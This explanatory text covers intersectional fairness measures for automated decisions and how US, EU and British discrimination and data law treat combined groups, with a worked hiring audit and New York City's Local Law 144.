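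An experiment on the Adult census data used separate cut-offs for women and men. Requiring equal rates of positive decisions raised women's rate and lowered men's. Gradually raising a required minimum rate instead increased women's rate until it matched men's, and then increased both together. A moderate minimum gave women the same rate as the equal-rates requirement did, with higher accuracy and no change in men's rate. Making the rates equal without lowering men's reduced accuracy more than the equal-rates requirement did. These results come from training data, so the exact trade-offs could differ for new people.

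Minimum rates can't create more jobs or university places, and accepting more borrowers isn't a benefit if they can't repay. Someone must also decide how high the minimum should be. Mittelstadt and colleagues see this as an advantage because people then have to discuss how much harm is acceptable to each group. Their method also applies different cut-offs to men and women, which some laws may forbid even when the aim is to help a disadvantaged group.

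## What discrimination law recognises, measures and permits

US law prohibits using different cut-offs for women and men on employment tests. The law also determines whether courts recognise Black women as a group, and whether anyone has to compare their outcomes with other people's. As of December 2026, the US federal government is abandoning the comparison of outcomes. That comparison is secure in the European Union, but groups defined by more than one characteristic have little recognition there outside pay disputes.

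### Combined groups in American courts

In *Jefferies v. Harris County Community Action Association* (1980), a federal appeals court, the Fifth Circuit, accepted the kind of claim that the St. Louis district court had refused in *DeGraffenreid* four years earlier. Dafro Jefferies, a Black woman, sued a Texas community agency that had failed to promote her. The agency had promoted a Black man, which defeated her separate claim of race discrimination. The Fifth Circuit held that an employer can discriminate against Black women even if it treats Black men and white women well, and it sent her combined race and sex claim back to the trial court. Pappoe (2019), in *The Shortcomings of Title VII for the Black Female Plaintiff*, explains that without such protection, Black women would have no viable remedy for discrimination specific to them.

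The Fifth Circuit gave two main reasons. Title VII bans discrimination because of "race, color, religion, sex, or national origin", and the judges read the "or" as covering any combination. They also relied on "sex-plus" cases, in which an employer mistreats some women but not all. In *Phillips v. Martin Marietta* (1971), for example, the Supreme Court had ruled against a company that hired fathers of small children but not mothers. The Fifth Circuit reasoned that if sex plus parenthood is covered, sex plus race should be too, since race is itself a protected attribute.

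That second reason led a district court in Washington to limit combined claims. In *Judge v. Marsh* (1986), the court accepted such claims but allowed only one "plus", fearing that discrimination law would otherwise become a "many-headed Hydra". On that reading, a Black Muslim woman can't rely on race, religion and sex together. The *DeGraffenreid* judge had the same fear about permutations, but with two attributes rather than three.

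*Lam v. University of Hawaii* (1994) extended the principle to Asian women. Maivan Lam, a law professor of Vietnamese descent, applied to direct a legal studies program. The trial court dismissed part of her case partly because the hiring committee had looked favorably on an Asian man and a white woman. The Ninth Circuit reversed, holding that a court must ask whether the employer discriminated on the basis of race and sex combined. It noted that Asian women face stereotypes that Asian men and white women do not.

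California wrote this principle into law with SB 1137, in force since January 2025. The state's civil rights, education and employment statutes now expressly cover discrimination based on any combination of protected characteristics. Federal law has no such clause, and the Supreme Court has never decided the question. According to *The Race Plus Sex Theory of Discrimination*, at least three federal appeals courts have "hesitantly embraced" the theory for Black women.

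These cases are about an employer's treatment of one person. An audit of outcome rates has more in common with *Frappied v. Affinity Black Hawk* (2020), in which women over 40 lost their jobs at a Colorado casino. The Tenth Circuit let them argue that a neutral layoff policy had fallen disproportionately on older women. It also said that a sex-plus case should compare plaintiffs with people of the opposite sex who share the other characteristic, so older women are compared with older men. By the same logic, Black women would be compared with Black men. Differential fairness would also compare Black women with white men and white women.

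Legal recognition hasn't made combined claims easy to win. Kotkin, a professor at Brooklyn Law School, examined a sample of rulings on whether discrimination cases should go to trial. Employers won 73% of the time in general, but 96% of the time when the worker had alleged discrimination on several grounds. Part of that difference may come from weak cases, since a worker with little evidence has reason to list every possible ground. The sample also mixes intersectional claims with claims that allege two grounds separately.

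### A pension case in Luxembourg, and a directive on pay

The European Union's highest court, the Court of Justice, has ruled the other way. David Parris, a lecturer at Trinity College Dublin, wanted his male partner to receive a survivor's pension. The college's pension scheme paid one only if the member had married or entered a civil partnership before turning 60. Ireland did not recognize civil partnerships until January 2011, when Parris was 64. The rule therefore worked like this:

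| Could the member qualify before 60? | Born before 1951 | Born in 1951 or later |
|---|---|---|
| Heterosexual | Yes | Yes |
| Gay | No | Yes |

In *Parris v. Trinity College Dublin* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice found no unlawful discrimination based on sexual orientation, because member states decide whether and when to recognize same-sex partnerships. It found none based on age, because EU law lets occupational pension schemes set age limits. It then held that combining two grounds can't create a new category of discrimination if discrimination isn't established on either ground alone. Juliane Kokott, the advocate general in the case, had advised that it could.

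Kanubala and Valera, in *On the Misalignment Between Legal Notions and Statistical Metrics of Intersectional Fairness*, treat Parris's case as a clear example of intersectional discrimination. They measure the interaction between two attributes as

$$\Delta = P_{11}-P_{10}-P_{01}+P_{00},$$

where the first subscript is 1 for gay members, the second is 1 for older members, and $P$ is the chance of qualifying. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, then $\Delta = 0-1-1+1=-1$. By their own definitions, though, discrimination is purely intersectional only if neither attribute has an average effect. With equal numbers in each cell, half of the gay members could qualify, compared with all of the heterosexual ones, and the gap by age is just as large. Their term for this pattern is *compounded* discrimination.

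In the two-by-two hiring example, a single-attribute test finds nothing, whereas in *Parris* the judges could see a gap on each attribute and held that each one was lawful. A better statistical test would not have helped the claimant. He needed a rule that two lawful reasons can add up to an unlawful result, and the Court declined to supply it.

EU legislation has since created one exception. The Pay Transparency Directive (2023/970), which member states had to write into national law by 7 June 2026, defines discrimination to include intersectional discrimination, which combines sex with any ground protected by the EU's directives on race and on equal treatment in employment, such as ethnic origin, disability or age. Courts can take intersectional discrimination into account when they set compensation. However, the directive applies only to pay disputes in which sex is one of the grounds,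 so it would not have helped Parris.

The directive also says that this definition gives employers no extra duty to collect data on anything but sex. The directive's main statistical check can therefore miss the groups it recognizes. Employers above a certain size must report pay gaps. A gap of 5% or more between women and men doing the same or equivalent work triggers a joint review with workers' representatives if the employer neither justifies it nor fixes it within six months. Suppose the men in a category earn €20 an hour on average, 80 white women also earn €20, and 20 Black women earn €16. The women's average is €19.20, a gap of 4%, so there is no review, although the Black women earn 20% less than the men.

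Some courts and countries in Europe go further. In *B.S. v. Spain* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights, which is not an EU body, criticized Spanish courts for ignoring the particular vulnerability of an African woman working as a prostitute who had accused police of abuse. Spain's 2022 equality law defines intersectional discrimination for all the grounds it protects.

### Section 14 of Britain's Equality Act

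Section 14 of Britain's Equality Act 2010 contains an express rule on combined discrimination, but no government has brought it into force. The coalition government announced in 2011 that it would not do so, citing the cost to business. Labour promised in its 2024 manifesto to strengthen protection against "dual discrimination".

Section 14 would be narrow even if it were in force. It covers combinations of exactly two of seven characteristics, and only *direct discrimination*, the British and EU term for treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic. It compares the claimant with a person who has neither characteristic, so a Black woman would compare herself with a white man. In the two-by-two example, the system also rejects white men, so section 14 would not help her. She would do better with an ordinary sex discrimination claim, because a Black man in her position would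 have been accepted. A US court could reach the same result under *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), in which the Supreme Court held that an employer breaks the law if changing the worker's sex would have changed the decision.

That route depends on the system using sex and race. If it used neutral data that happened to produce the same pattern, the claim would have to rest on outcomes, and comparing women with men would show no gap.

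Without section 14, British tribunals generally have to consider each ground separately. In *Bahl v. Law Society* (2004), the Court of Appeal held that a tribunal had been wrong to find that an Asian woman suffered race and sex discrimination without identifying the evidence for each. But in *Ministry of Defence v. DeBique* (2010), an appeal tribunal considered the joint effect of two disadvantages when it upheld the claim of a soldier from St. Vincent, a single mother. The army required her to be available at all hours, a disadvantage linked to her sex, and immigration rules kept her from bringing a relative to Britain to look after her child, a disadvantage linked to her nationality.

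### The four-fifths rule in court

Differential fairness and the other measures of outcome rates have their closest legal relative in *disparate impact*, the American term for a neutral rule that burdens one group more than another. Treating people differently because of a protected attribute is *disparate treatment*. The Supreme Court recognized claims of disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), about a company that required a high school diploma or a passing score on an intelligence test for jobs where neither was significantly related to performance. Congress put the doctrine into Title VII in 1991. A case has three steps:

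1. The worker shows that a particular employment practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity.
3. The worker can still win by showing that the employer refused an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The four-fifths rule applies only to the first step, and it isn't binding even there. It comes from guidelines that four federal agencies adopted in 1978 to explain when they would take enforcement action. Under the official text, the eCFR's *Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures (1978)* (1978), agencies will "generally" regard a ratio below 80% as evidence of adverse impact. A smaller difference may count if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer discouraged some groups from applying. A larger difference may not count if it is based on small numbers.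 The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces Title VII, called the rule a "rule of thumb" in its guidance on hiring algorithms, EEOC (2025), which it took down in January 2025.

Courts often prefer tests of statistical significance. In *Jones v. City of Boston* (2014), more than 99% of white police officers and more than 98% of Black officers passed a hair drug test. The ratio of these pass rates, about 0.99, easily meets the four-fifths rule, but the First Circuit still found a disparate impact because the difference was too large to be due to chance over thousands of tests. Black officers failed several times as often as white officers, which $\epsilon$ would have shown because it compares refusals as well as acceptances.

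Under Title VII, an employer can be liable for a discriminatory step in a selection process even if the final results don't disadvantage the group. In *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982), 26 of 48 Black candidates for promotion passed a written test (54%), as did 206 of 259 white candidates (80%). The state then promoted 11 of the Black candidates (23%) and 35 of the white candidates (14%). The Supreme Court still allowed the Black candidates who had failed the test to sue, because Title VII protects individuals and promoting other Black candidates did not compensate them. An auditor who calculates $\epsilon$ only for final decisions could miss such a violation.

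**Sex-by-race comparisons.** The 1978 guidelines require employers to keep records by sex and by race or ethnic group. In official questions and answers, reproduced in the EEOC's *Uniform Employee Selection Guidelines*, the agencies said that employers should compare men with women and the racial groups with one another, but need not compare subgroups such as Black women and white men. They reasoned that a neutral procedure with no adverse impact on any race or sex was unlikely to have one on a subgroup, but added that the apparent exclusion of a subgroup might still suggest discrimination.

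That reasoning is mathematically backwards, because equal rates for each sex and each race do not guarantee equal rates for their combinations. In Foulds and colleagues' admissions example, the university fails the four-fifths rule only when gender and race are combined. An employer with the same rates would have met everything the agencies asked for.

**Groups under 2%.** Employers need to calculate adverse impact only for groups that make up at least 2% of the area's labor force or 2% of the relevant workforce. A group below both thresholds is left out of the annual check, whatever its outcome rate. The area threshold avoids one problem with weighting groups by size, which is that an employer can make a group smaller by excluding it. If combinations of race and sex counted as groups, the General Motors plant in *DeGraffenreid* would have had to include Black women in the check despite having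 excluded them in the past, because they made up far more than 2% of the area's population.

The agencies illustrate the problem of small numbers with an employer who hires 3 of 20 men (15%) and 1 of 10 women (10%). The ratio of the rates is 0.67, but hiring one more woman and one fewer man would make the women's rate higher. The agencies would not act on these figures alone, but they may look at results over a longer period or from similar employers. Like Himmelreich and colleagues' optimist, they presume that the employer is fair until the data show otherwise.

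### The federal retreat from disparate impact

On 23 April 2025, President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, "Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy", which orders federal agencies to stop enforcing disparate-impact rules as far as the law allows. In September, the EEOC told its staff to close pending complaints based only on disparate impact. In December, the Justice Department removed disparate impact from its regulations under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act, which covers organizations that receive federal money. Private plaintiffs had been unable to enforce those disparate-impact regulations since *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), so no one can enforce them now.

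The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the Justice Department's in-house legal advisers dated 9 June, sets out the legal theory behind the retreat. They argue that employers who fear liability for unequal results will make decisions based on race to avoid it, and that the Constitution forbids the government to create that pressure. In their view, disparate-impact liability can survive only as a way to "smoke out" likely intentional discrimination, a phrase from a 2009 opinion by Justice Antonin Scalia.

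Each of the three steps then becomes harder for workers. They must prove that the specific practice caused the gap, and cannot rely on an overall imbalance to do so. The opinion presumes that aptitude tests, background checks and diploma requirements are job-related, and only a practice with "no plausible job-relatedness" can create liability. Any alternative the workers propose must be just as effective and no more costly. The opinion also calls the 1978 guidelines unconstitutional, partly because they require an employer whose test has an adverse impact to document between 19 and 34 "essential" items to justify it.

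The Office of Legal Counsel concludes that disparate impact law protects majority groups as well as minorities, contrary to what some scholars had argued. It cites *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025), in which the Supreme Court held that members of majority groups face no extra burden in disparate treatment cases. On this point the opinion supports an intersectional measure, because Requirement B also covers every combination, including white men.

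This opinion guides federal agencies but doesn't bind courts, and its second step is hard to reconcile with the statute. Congress put the burden of demonstrating business necessity on the employer, and a presumption that most tests are job-related moves much of that burden to the worker. The law firm Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance* summarizes related objections from former leaders of the federal equal employment agencies. They say that the Supreme Court has enforced both parts of Title VII for decades without finding a constitutional conflict, and they point out that no other justice joined the Scalia opinion. The Justice Department's best reply is that the Court left the constitutional question open in the same case and has since voiced concern about liability based on statistics alone.

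Agencies have acted on the opinion without waiting for a court ruling. The Office of Personnel Management, which sets hiring rules for the federal civil service, removed the 1978 guidelines from its regulations effective 31 July 2026. The EEOC's copy still applied to private employers at that point, according to NT Lakis' *OPM Removes Uniform Guidelines References from Federal Hiring Regulations*. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the EEOC has sent its repeal to the White House for review. The agency projected a final rule for November and an effective date in January 2027, according to the National Law Review, but none appears to have been issued by early December. Colvin's (2026) *EEOC votes to rescind Obama-era conviction and arrest record guidance* reports that the commissioners also voted in October to rescind their 2012 guidance on applicants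 with criminal records.

A proposal to stop collecting data may matter more for intersectional audits. Since 1966, private employers with at least 100 workers have had to report each year how many people they employ by job category, sex and race. The form counts each combination separately, so it shows, for example, how many Black women hold executive jobs. In July 2026, the EEOC's commissioners voted 2–1 to propose abolishing this report and five similar ones (EEOC, 2026). According to *US civil rights agency moves to end demographic data collection* (Olson and Savage, 2026), Andrea Lucas, who chairs the agency, said the reports may encourage employers to discriminate in order to diversify. Kalpana Kotagal, who voted against the proposal, said ending the reports would damage the agency's ability to protect workers.

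None of this changes Title VII itself. A worker who has filed a complaint with the EEOC can take a disparate-impact case to court after the agency closes its file, and the judge will apply the 1991 statute and the Supreme Court's precedents. A worker who wins can get back pay and a change in the employer's practice, but not compensation for distress. Few workers are likely to bring such a case alone, because the statistical evidence it needs is expensive.

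Several states have moved in the opposite direction from the federal government. New Jersey adopted detailed rules on disparate impact in December 2025. Since January 2026, Illinois employers have been liable for using artificial intelligence that has a discriminatory effect, regardless of intent. California also recognizes disparate impact and, since SB 1137, groups defined by combined characteristics, so it is probably the best American forum for a claim based on the outcome rates of Black women. New York City requires audits of some hiring software to report results for combinations of sex and race.

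### Indirect discrimination in Europe

The EU equivalent of disparate impact is *indirect discrimination*. It occurs when an apparently neutral rule would put people with a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage, unless the rule has a legitimate aim and is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve it. The US Justice Department now proposes a looser standard than "necessary", under which a practice need only be rational, convenient or helpful.

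No EU rule sets a threshold like 80%. In *Seymour-Smith* (1999), the Court of Justice considered a British law that protected workers from unfair dismissal only after two years in a job. In 1985, 77.4% of men and 68.9% of women met that condition, a ratio of 0.89. The Court thought those figures alone did not show a considerable enough difference, but said a smaller gap could be enough if it lasted a long time. When the case returned to Britain, most of the judges in the House of Lords did find a considerable difference, though they also found it justified. A fixed threshold would have prevented the two courts from reading the same figures differently.

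The words "would put" in the later directives also mean that a claimant may not need statistics. A court can conclude from the nature of a rule that it will disadvantage a group. This helps small groups, whose numbers may never be large enough for a reliable statistical test. It helps less with software, where it may be impossible to tell from the rule who will be disadvantaged.

British law has the same concept. In *Essop v. Home Office* (2017), candidates for promotion in the civil service had to pass a test. The pass rate of Black and minority ethnic candidates was 40.3% of the white candidates' rate, and the pass rate of candidates aged 35 or over was 37.4% of the younger candidates' rate. Nobody knew why. The Supreme Court held that the claimants had to show only that the test produced the disadvantage, not explain the cause. This helps anyone challenging an opaque system. But the figures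 again covered each attribute separately, so they don't show how older minority candidates fared.

EU law protects different attributes in different areas of life. The ban on race discrimination covers employment, education, social protection, and goods and services. The ban on sex discrimination covers employment and most goods and services. Religion, disability, age and sexual orientation are protected EU-wide only in employment. If a bank audits its lending in several member states by sex, race and disability, EU law therefore covers only sex and race. National law covers disability in some countries but not others.

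### How far an American employer may go to correct a gap

Some corrections are plainly unlawful. Since 1991, Title VII has prohibited employers from adjusting employment test scores or using different cut-offs by race, color, religion, sex or national origin. This rules out the separate thresholds that Mittelstadt and colleagues used in their experiment on minimum rates, at least for hiring tests.

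*Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009) limits what an employer can do after seeing the results. New Haven, Connecticut, gave its firefighters two promotion exams, with these pass rates:

| Exam | White | Black | Hispanic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Captain | 64% | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| Lieutenant | 58.1% | 31.6% | 20% |

The ratios to the white rate ranged from 0.34 to 0.59, far below four-fifths. The city discarded the results because it feared a disparate-impact suit, and a group of white and Hispanic firefighters sued. The Supreme Court ruled for them 5–4, holding that discarding the results because of the candidates' race was disparate treatment. The city could justify this only with a "strong basis in evidence" that it would have lost a disparate-impact suit. Failing the four-fifths rule was not enough, because the city might still have won by showing that the exams were job-related.

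An organization that discovers a high $\epsilon$ in its decisions is in New Haven's position. The measure establishes a gap, which is the first step of a disparate-impact case, but not the second or third step. To act safely after the decisions have been made, the organization also needs evidence that its system predicts job performance poorly, or that an equally good system with a smaller gap is available.

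A company has more freedom while it is still designing a test or model. The majority in *Ricci* said that an employer may consider how to design a test so that people of every race have a fair opportunity. On that basis, a company could compare several models during development and choose the one with the lowest $\epsilon$ among those that predict equally well. The Office of Legal Counsel, however, argues that even a race-neutral step is intentional discrimination if its purpose is to change the racial balance. If courts adopt that view, choosing a model because of its $\epsilon$ could be evidence against the company.

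Training a system with a penalty on $\epsilon$ falls between these cases. The system uses race and sex while it learns but need not use them when it decides, so everyone can face the same rule. Foulds and Pan note that leaving protected attributes out of a system prevents disparate treatment, in the sense of different criteria for different groups, but not disparate impact, because other data such as zip codes can stand in for race. It is disputed whether using the attributes only in training is lawful, and the Supreme Court has not ruled on it.

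*Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023) is the most serious obstacle to requirement E. The Supreme Court held that Harvard and the University of North Carolina broke the law by considering applicants' race. Universities may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected their life, but must judge the applicant as an individual. They can't rely on the disadvantages that society imposes on a group, which are the basis of requirement E. The Court said that, outside prisons, its decisions had accepted race-based government action only to remedy specific, identified discrimination that broke the law.

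The Court also complained that categories such as "Asian" lump together people from very different backgrounds, and it took this as a reason not to use the categories at all. Wang and colleagues make the same complaint, but they recommend measuring more carefully, by judging systems on the finest groups available.

*Harvard* concerned universities, not employers. Two older rulings, *United Steelworkers v. Weber* (1979) and *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), still permit employers some voluntary affirmative action. As ASE's *What's New at the EEOC* explains, the employer must have identified a manifest imbalance in a traditionally segregated job category, and the measure must be temporary and must not unnecessarily harm other workers' interests. The EEOC has now withdrawn its guidelines on such plans. According to AGG's *What Employers Need to Know About the EEOC’s Rescission*, this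 doesn't make the plans illegal, but it removes a safe harbor that protected employers who followed the guidelines. *Weber* remains the law until the Supreme Court overrules it, but many lawyers doubt that the current Court would decide it the same way, and the Justice Department has hinted as much.

### Positive action in Europe

EU law allows member states to maintain or adopt measures that compensate for disadvantages linked to a protected characteristic. This *positive action* does not require proof that the particular employer discriminated, so it leaves room for requirement E that American law does not. The room is limited, and the Court of Justice marked out its edges in three cases about women's jobs:

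| Case | Preference | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Kalanke* (1995) | Automatic priority for equally qualified women | Unlawful |
| *Marschall* (1997) | Priority for equally qualified women, unless reasons specific to a male candidate tilt the balance | Lawful |
| *Abrahamsson* (2000) | Priority for women who are qualified, but less so than a male candidate | Unlawful |

An employer may therefore use a protected attribute to break a tie, as long as it also considers each candidate individually. The EU's directive on company boards applies this approach to large listed companies. It set them a target, to be met by 30 June 2026, of at least 40% of non-executive directors, or 33% of all directors, from the underrepresented sex. The target is for women or men as a whole, so a company could meet it without appointing any women from ethnic minorities.

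Ties are rarer in software than in these cases, since a system can rank candidates to several decimal places. A British tribunal rejected the use of a pass mark to create ties in *Furlong v. Chief Constable of Cheshire Police* (2019). The police force had treated 127 candidates who passed an interview as equally qualified, then given priority to those from underrepresented groups. The tribunal found that the force had discriminated unlawfully against a strong candidate who was white, male and heterosexual. Britain's Equality Act permits a preference only between candidates who really are as qualified as each other.

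Equalizing outcome rates by changing many individual decisions would go well beyond a tie-break. European organizations have more freedom to change the criteria that apply to everyone, and indirect discrimination law may require them to change a criterion that isn't necessary. Wachter and colleagues see this as a reason for European courts to favor bias-transforming measures. They are arguing about what the law implies, and no EU directive requires anyone to reach a particular $\epsilon$.

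### Using sensitive data to look for bias

An auditor can't calculate any of these measures without knowing who belongs to which group. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts the processing of *special categories* of data, which include racial or ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, but not sex or age. A company can therefore compare women with men fairly easily, but needs a special justification to compare Black women with white women.

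Article 10(5) of the EU's AI Act lets providers of high-risk AI systems, including those for hiring and credit scoring, process special categories of data where this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. The provider must show that other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not be enough. It must also restrict access to the data, keep them from other parties, delete them once it has corrected the bias, and record why it needed them.

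The permission does not extend to companies that only use such a system, though they often hold the records of real decisions. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a new Article 4a that would cover these companies, as well as AI systems outside the high-risk list. The proposal required the processing to be necessary, not "strictly" necessary. The EU's legislators negotiated over that word, among other points, in 2026, so anyone planning an audit should use the consolidated text of the Act, not Article 10 as first published.

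Deleting the data after correction also makes intersectional audits harder. Assessing a group with 30 members this year may require several years of records. An organization could keep each group's totals, which are usually no longer personal data, but very small totals can still identify people.

Britain is more permissive. Its Data Protection Act 2018 allows organizations to process data on ethnicity, religion, health and sexual orientation to monitor equality of opportunity, as long as they don't use the data for decisions about individuals. In the United States, no general federal law stops a private employer from analyzing race and sex in its records. The risk that a plaintiff may obtain the analysis is a greater deterrent there.

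### The five requirements in each legal system

The table covers settled law and leaves out proposals and scholars' arguments.

| Requirement | United States (federal) | European Union | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Several attributes | Supports | Supports at work, unevenly elsewhere | Supports |
| B. Every combination | Some appeals courts support it; the 1978 guidelines ignore it | Obstructs it under *Parris*, except for pay | Mostly ignores it while section 14 is not in force |
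| C. Each attribute alone | Supports | Supports | Supports |
| D. Minority groups | Equal rights for small groups, but ignores those under 2% in routine checks | Supports, with no minimum size | Supports, with no minimum size |
| E. Structural disparities | Obstructs most corrections based on race | Permits limited correction, rarely requires it | Permits limited correction, rarely requires it |

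Requirement C is the only one that all three jurisdictions fully support, because the law developed around single attributes. An organization that uses differential fairness to meet requirement B will usually measure more than the law requires, which is lawful in all three jurisdictions if it has the right to hold the data.

Under requirement E, US and European law differ in what an organization may do with the result. A US employer with a high $\epsilon$ may look for a better test that is open to everyone on the same terms, and may remove criteria that don't predict performance. A European employer may also prefer a woman over an equally qualified man where women are underrepresented. Neither may simply hire by group until the rates are equal.

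## Selecting a measure for a particular use

Laws that require organizations to look for bias rarely say how to measure it. Němeček and colleagues note that the EU's AI Act requires "appropriate measures" against bias but leaves developers to choose among many definitions. Foulds and Pan's guidelines help an organization decide whether to aim for equal outcome rates. The organization then has to decide which harm to prevent, which rate to compare, whether to use ratios or differences, which group to use as the benchmark, how large a gap to tolerate, and how to handle groups too small to assess.

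### The harm and the rate to compare

Someone who is turned down for a job loses a benefit even if the employer made no mistake, so a hiring audit should usually start with outcome rates. In medical diagnosis, the harm comes from mistakes such as missing a disease, so error rates are more relevant.

A demeaning portrayal is harder to measure. Foulds and colleagues cite a critique of Google's search engine that examined the results for phrases such as "Black girls". An auditor can count how often a group appears near the top of a list. Ghosh, Genuit and Reagan (2021), in *Characterizing Intersectional Group Fairness with Worst-Case Comparisons*, divide a group's share of the top results by its share of the population. But a count can't show whether a picture or description is degrading, so people from the group need to look at the results.

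For error rates, Morina, Oliinyk and colleagues (2019), in *Auditing and Achieving Intersectional Fairness in Classification Problems*, extend differential fairness. If $Y$ is the true outcome and $\hat{Y}$ is the system's prediction, they require

$$e^{-\epsilon}\le\frac{P(\hat{Y}=1\mid Y=1,s_i)}{P(\hat{Y}=1\mid Y=1,s_j)}\le e^{\epsilon}$$

for every two intersectional groups $s_i$ and $s_j$. This compares *true positive rates*, such as the share of qualified applicants a system accepts. Replacing $Y=1$ with $Y=0$ gives a comparison of false positive rates, and a version called *equalized odds* limits both. Morina and colleagues prove that these limits also protect single-attribute groups, as limits on outcome rates do.

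Ghosh and colleagues use a simpler calculation that works with almost any rate. They divide the lowest rate among the intersectional groups by the highest, so a result of 1 means all groups have the same rate. For hiring rates, this is the ratio used in the four-fifths rule, applied to the two groups furthest apart.

The result can depend heavily on which rate the auditor picks. Ghosh and colleagues examined a model that predicts whether law students will pass the bar exam. Among students who passed, the model wrongly predicted failure for 0.24% of Asian women and 6.53% of Black men, the lowest and highest rates. The ratio of these error rates is 0.04, which looks terrible. But the same predictions were correct for 99.76% of the Asian women and 93.47% of the Black men, and the ratio of these accuracy rates is 0.94, which looks fine.

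If the harm is a wrong prediction of failure, the auditor should compare the rates of those mistakes directly, because a high rate of correct predictions can hide large differences between error rates. The auditor should also be somewhat cautious about the ratio of 0.04, because a single mistake among 417 people would produce an error rate of 0.24%. A second mistake would raise the ratio to about 0.06, because white women would then have the lowest error rate.

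### Ratios, differences and the benchmark group

Hiring rates of 8% and 20% differ by 12 percentage points, as do rates of 80% and 92%. The ratio is 0.40 in the first case and 0.87 in the second. Ratios are useful for scarce benefits because they compare people's chances of getting one. Foulds and colleagues also prove that one group's expected benefit can't be more than $e^\epsilon$ times another's, however someone values the possible outcomes, provided no value is negative.

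Differences are often better than ratios for rare errors, because the ratios can become enormous. Morina and colleagues tested a model on the Adult census data and found an $\epsilon$ of about 8.14 for false positive rates, which corresponds to a ratio of about 3,400. A ratio that large requires the lowest rate to be below 0.03%. One group probably had no false positives, so its estimated rate came mostly from statistical smoothing. When Morina and colleagues adjusted the predictions to make the ratio 400 times smaller, one method changed few people's predictions and lowered the true positive rate only from 54.5% to 53.8%.

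The auditor also has to choose whether to compare each group with the average or with the best-treated group. Comparing with the average is more stable but less strict. If one group's rate is 0.8 times the average and another's is 1.25 times, both are within the four-fifths limit of the average, but the first group's rate is only 0.64 times the second's.

The best-treated group can be a poor benchmark if it is tiny, because its rate may be high largely by chance. One solution is to use the highest rate among groups above a minimum size, and to report smaller groups with even higher rates separately. The minimum size should apply only to the choice of benchmark, so that smaller groups are still protected.

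### The tolerance and the smallest groups

The four-fifths threshold is a reasonable warning level for hiring, but there is no reason to assume it suits cancer screening or policing. A tolerance should reflect how serious the harm is and how easily people can correct a wrong decision. For benefits without a fixed quota, the organization should also set a minimum rate for every group, so that it can't pass by lowering the rates of better-off groups.

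Whoever evaluates the system should choose the measure and set the tolerance before looking at the results. Otherwise, they can switch from a ratio to a difference, or from comparing hiring rates to comparing refusal rates, until the system passes.

The auditor should also decide in advance how to handle small groups. An auditor can specify how precise an estimate must be to support a verdict, and which years or job openings to combine if the estimate is not precise enough. If the data are still insufficient, the auditor should report the group as not assessed.

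### A hiring case with 10,000 applicants

Suppose an employer uses software to select from 10,000 applicants:

| Group | Hired | Hiring rate | Ratio to highest | Weighted gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White men | 1,000 of 5,000 | 20% | 1.00 | 0.0038 |
| White women | 760 of 4,000 | 19% | 0.95 | 0.0010 |
| Black men | 153 of 850 | 18% | 0.90 | 0.0011 |
| Black women | 12 of 150 | 8% | 0.40 | 0.0017 |

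The harm is a lost job opportunity, so it makes sense to compare outcome rates first. The employer hires 19.7% of men and 18.6% of women, a ratio of 0.94. It hires 19.6% of white applicants and 16.5% of Black applicants, a ratio of 0.84. Both ratios pass the four-fifths rule, but the hiring rate for Black women is 40% of the rate for white men.

If the small disadvantages for white women and Black men added up, Black women would have a rate of 17%. Nine points of the 12-percentage-point gap between Black women and white men are therefore specific to the combination of race and sex. Single-attribute tests miss this because Black women are only 15% of the Black applicants and under 4% of the women.

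Subgroup fairness barely reflects Black women's low hiring rate. The overall hiring rate is 19.25%, so the weighted gap for Black women is $0.015\times(0.1925-0.08)=0.0017$. White men have the largest weighted gap, because they are half of the applicants and their hiring rate is slightly above average. Even if the employer had hired no Black women, their weighted gap would have been only 0.0029. Differential fairness gives an $\epsilon$ of $\ln 2.5=0.916$, from comparing Black women with white men.

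This result is very unlikely to be due to chance. If Black women had the same 19.4% chance of being hired as everyone else, the employer would hire about 29 of the 150, and the probability of hiring 12 or fewer would be about 1 in 12,000. Testing four groups increases the chance of a false alarm, but not nearly enough to explain this result. The usual 95% interval for the ratio of Black women's hiring rate to white men's runs from 0.23 to 0.69. Correcting for three comparisons with white men raises the upper limit to 0.78, still below four-fifths.

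If only 30 Black women had applied and the employer had hired two, their hiring rate would be even lower, at 6.7%. But a rate that low would occur by chance about 5% of the time, before any correction for testing several groups. In that case, the auditor should report that the data are insufficient and combine them with other hiring rounds.

The test rules out luck as a plausible explanation, but it doesn't identify the cause. The employer should look at which stage of the process rejects Black women, which jobs they applied for, and whether the software's criteria predict performance in those jobs.

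### New York City's Local Law 144

New York City's Local Law 144 is one of the few laws that require a calculation like this. The city enacted it in 2021 and began enforcing it in July 2023. Employers may not use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has examined them within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and notify candidates who live in the city.

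The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires auditors to calculate an *impact ratio* for each group by dividing its selection rate by the highest group's rate. They must do this separately for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for the combinations of the two. In the hiring example, these calculations would reveal the ratio of 0.40.

However, an auditor may leave a group out of the impact ratios if it makes up less than 2% of the data. Black women are 1.5% of the applicants, so they could be left out, and the lowest ratio published for combinations of race and sex could then be 0.90. The summary must still give the number of Black women who applied, their selection rate and the auditor's reason for excluding them. A reader could divide 8% by 20% to get the missing ratio of 0.40, but someone who looked only at the published ratios would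 miss the disparity.

The city's 2% threshold is also weaker than the federal one, which accounts for the local labor force. Because the city counts only people in the audit data, an employer that discourages Black women from applying could push them below the threshold.

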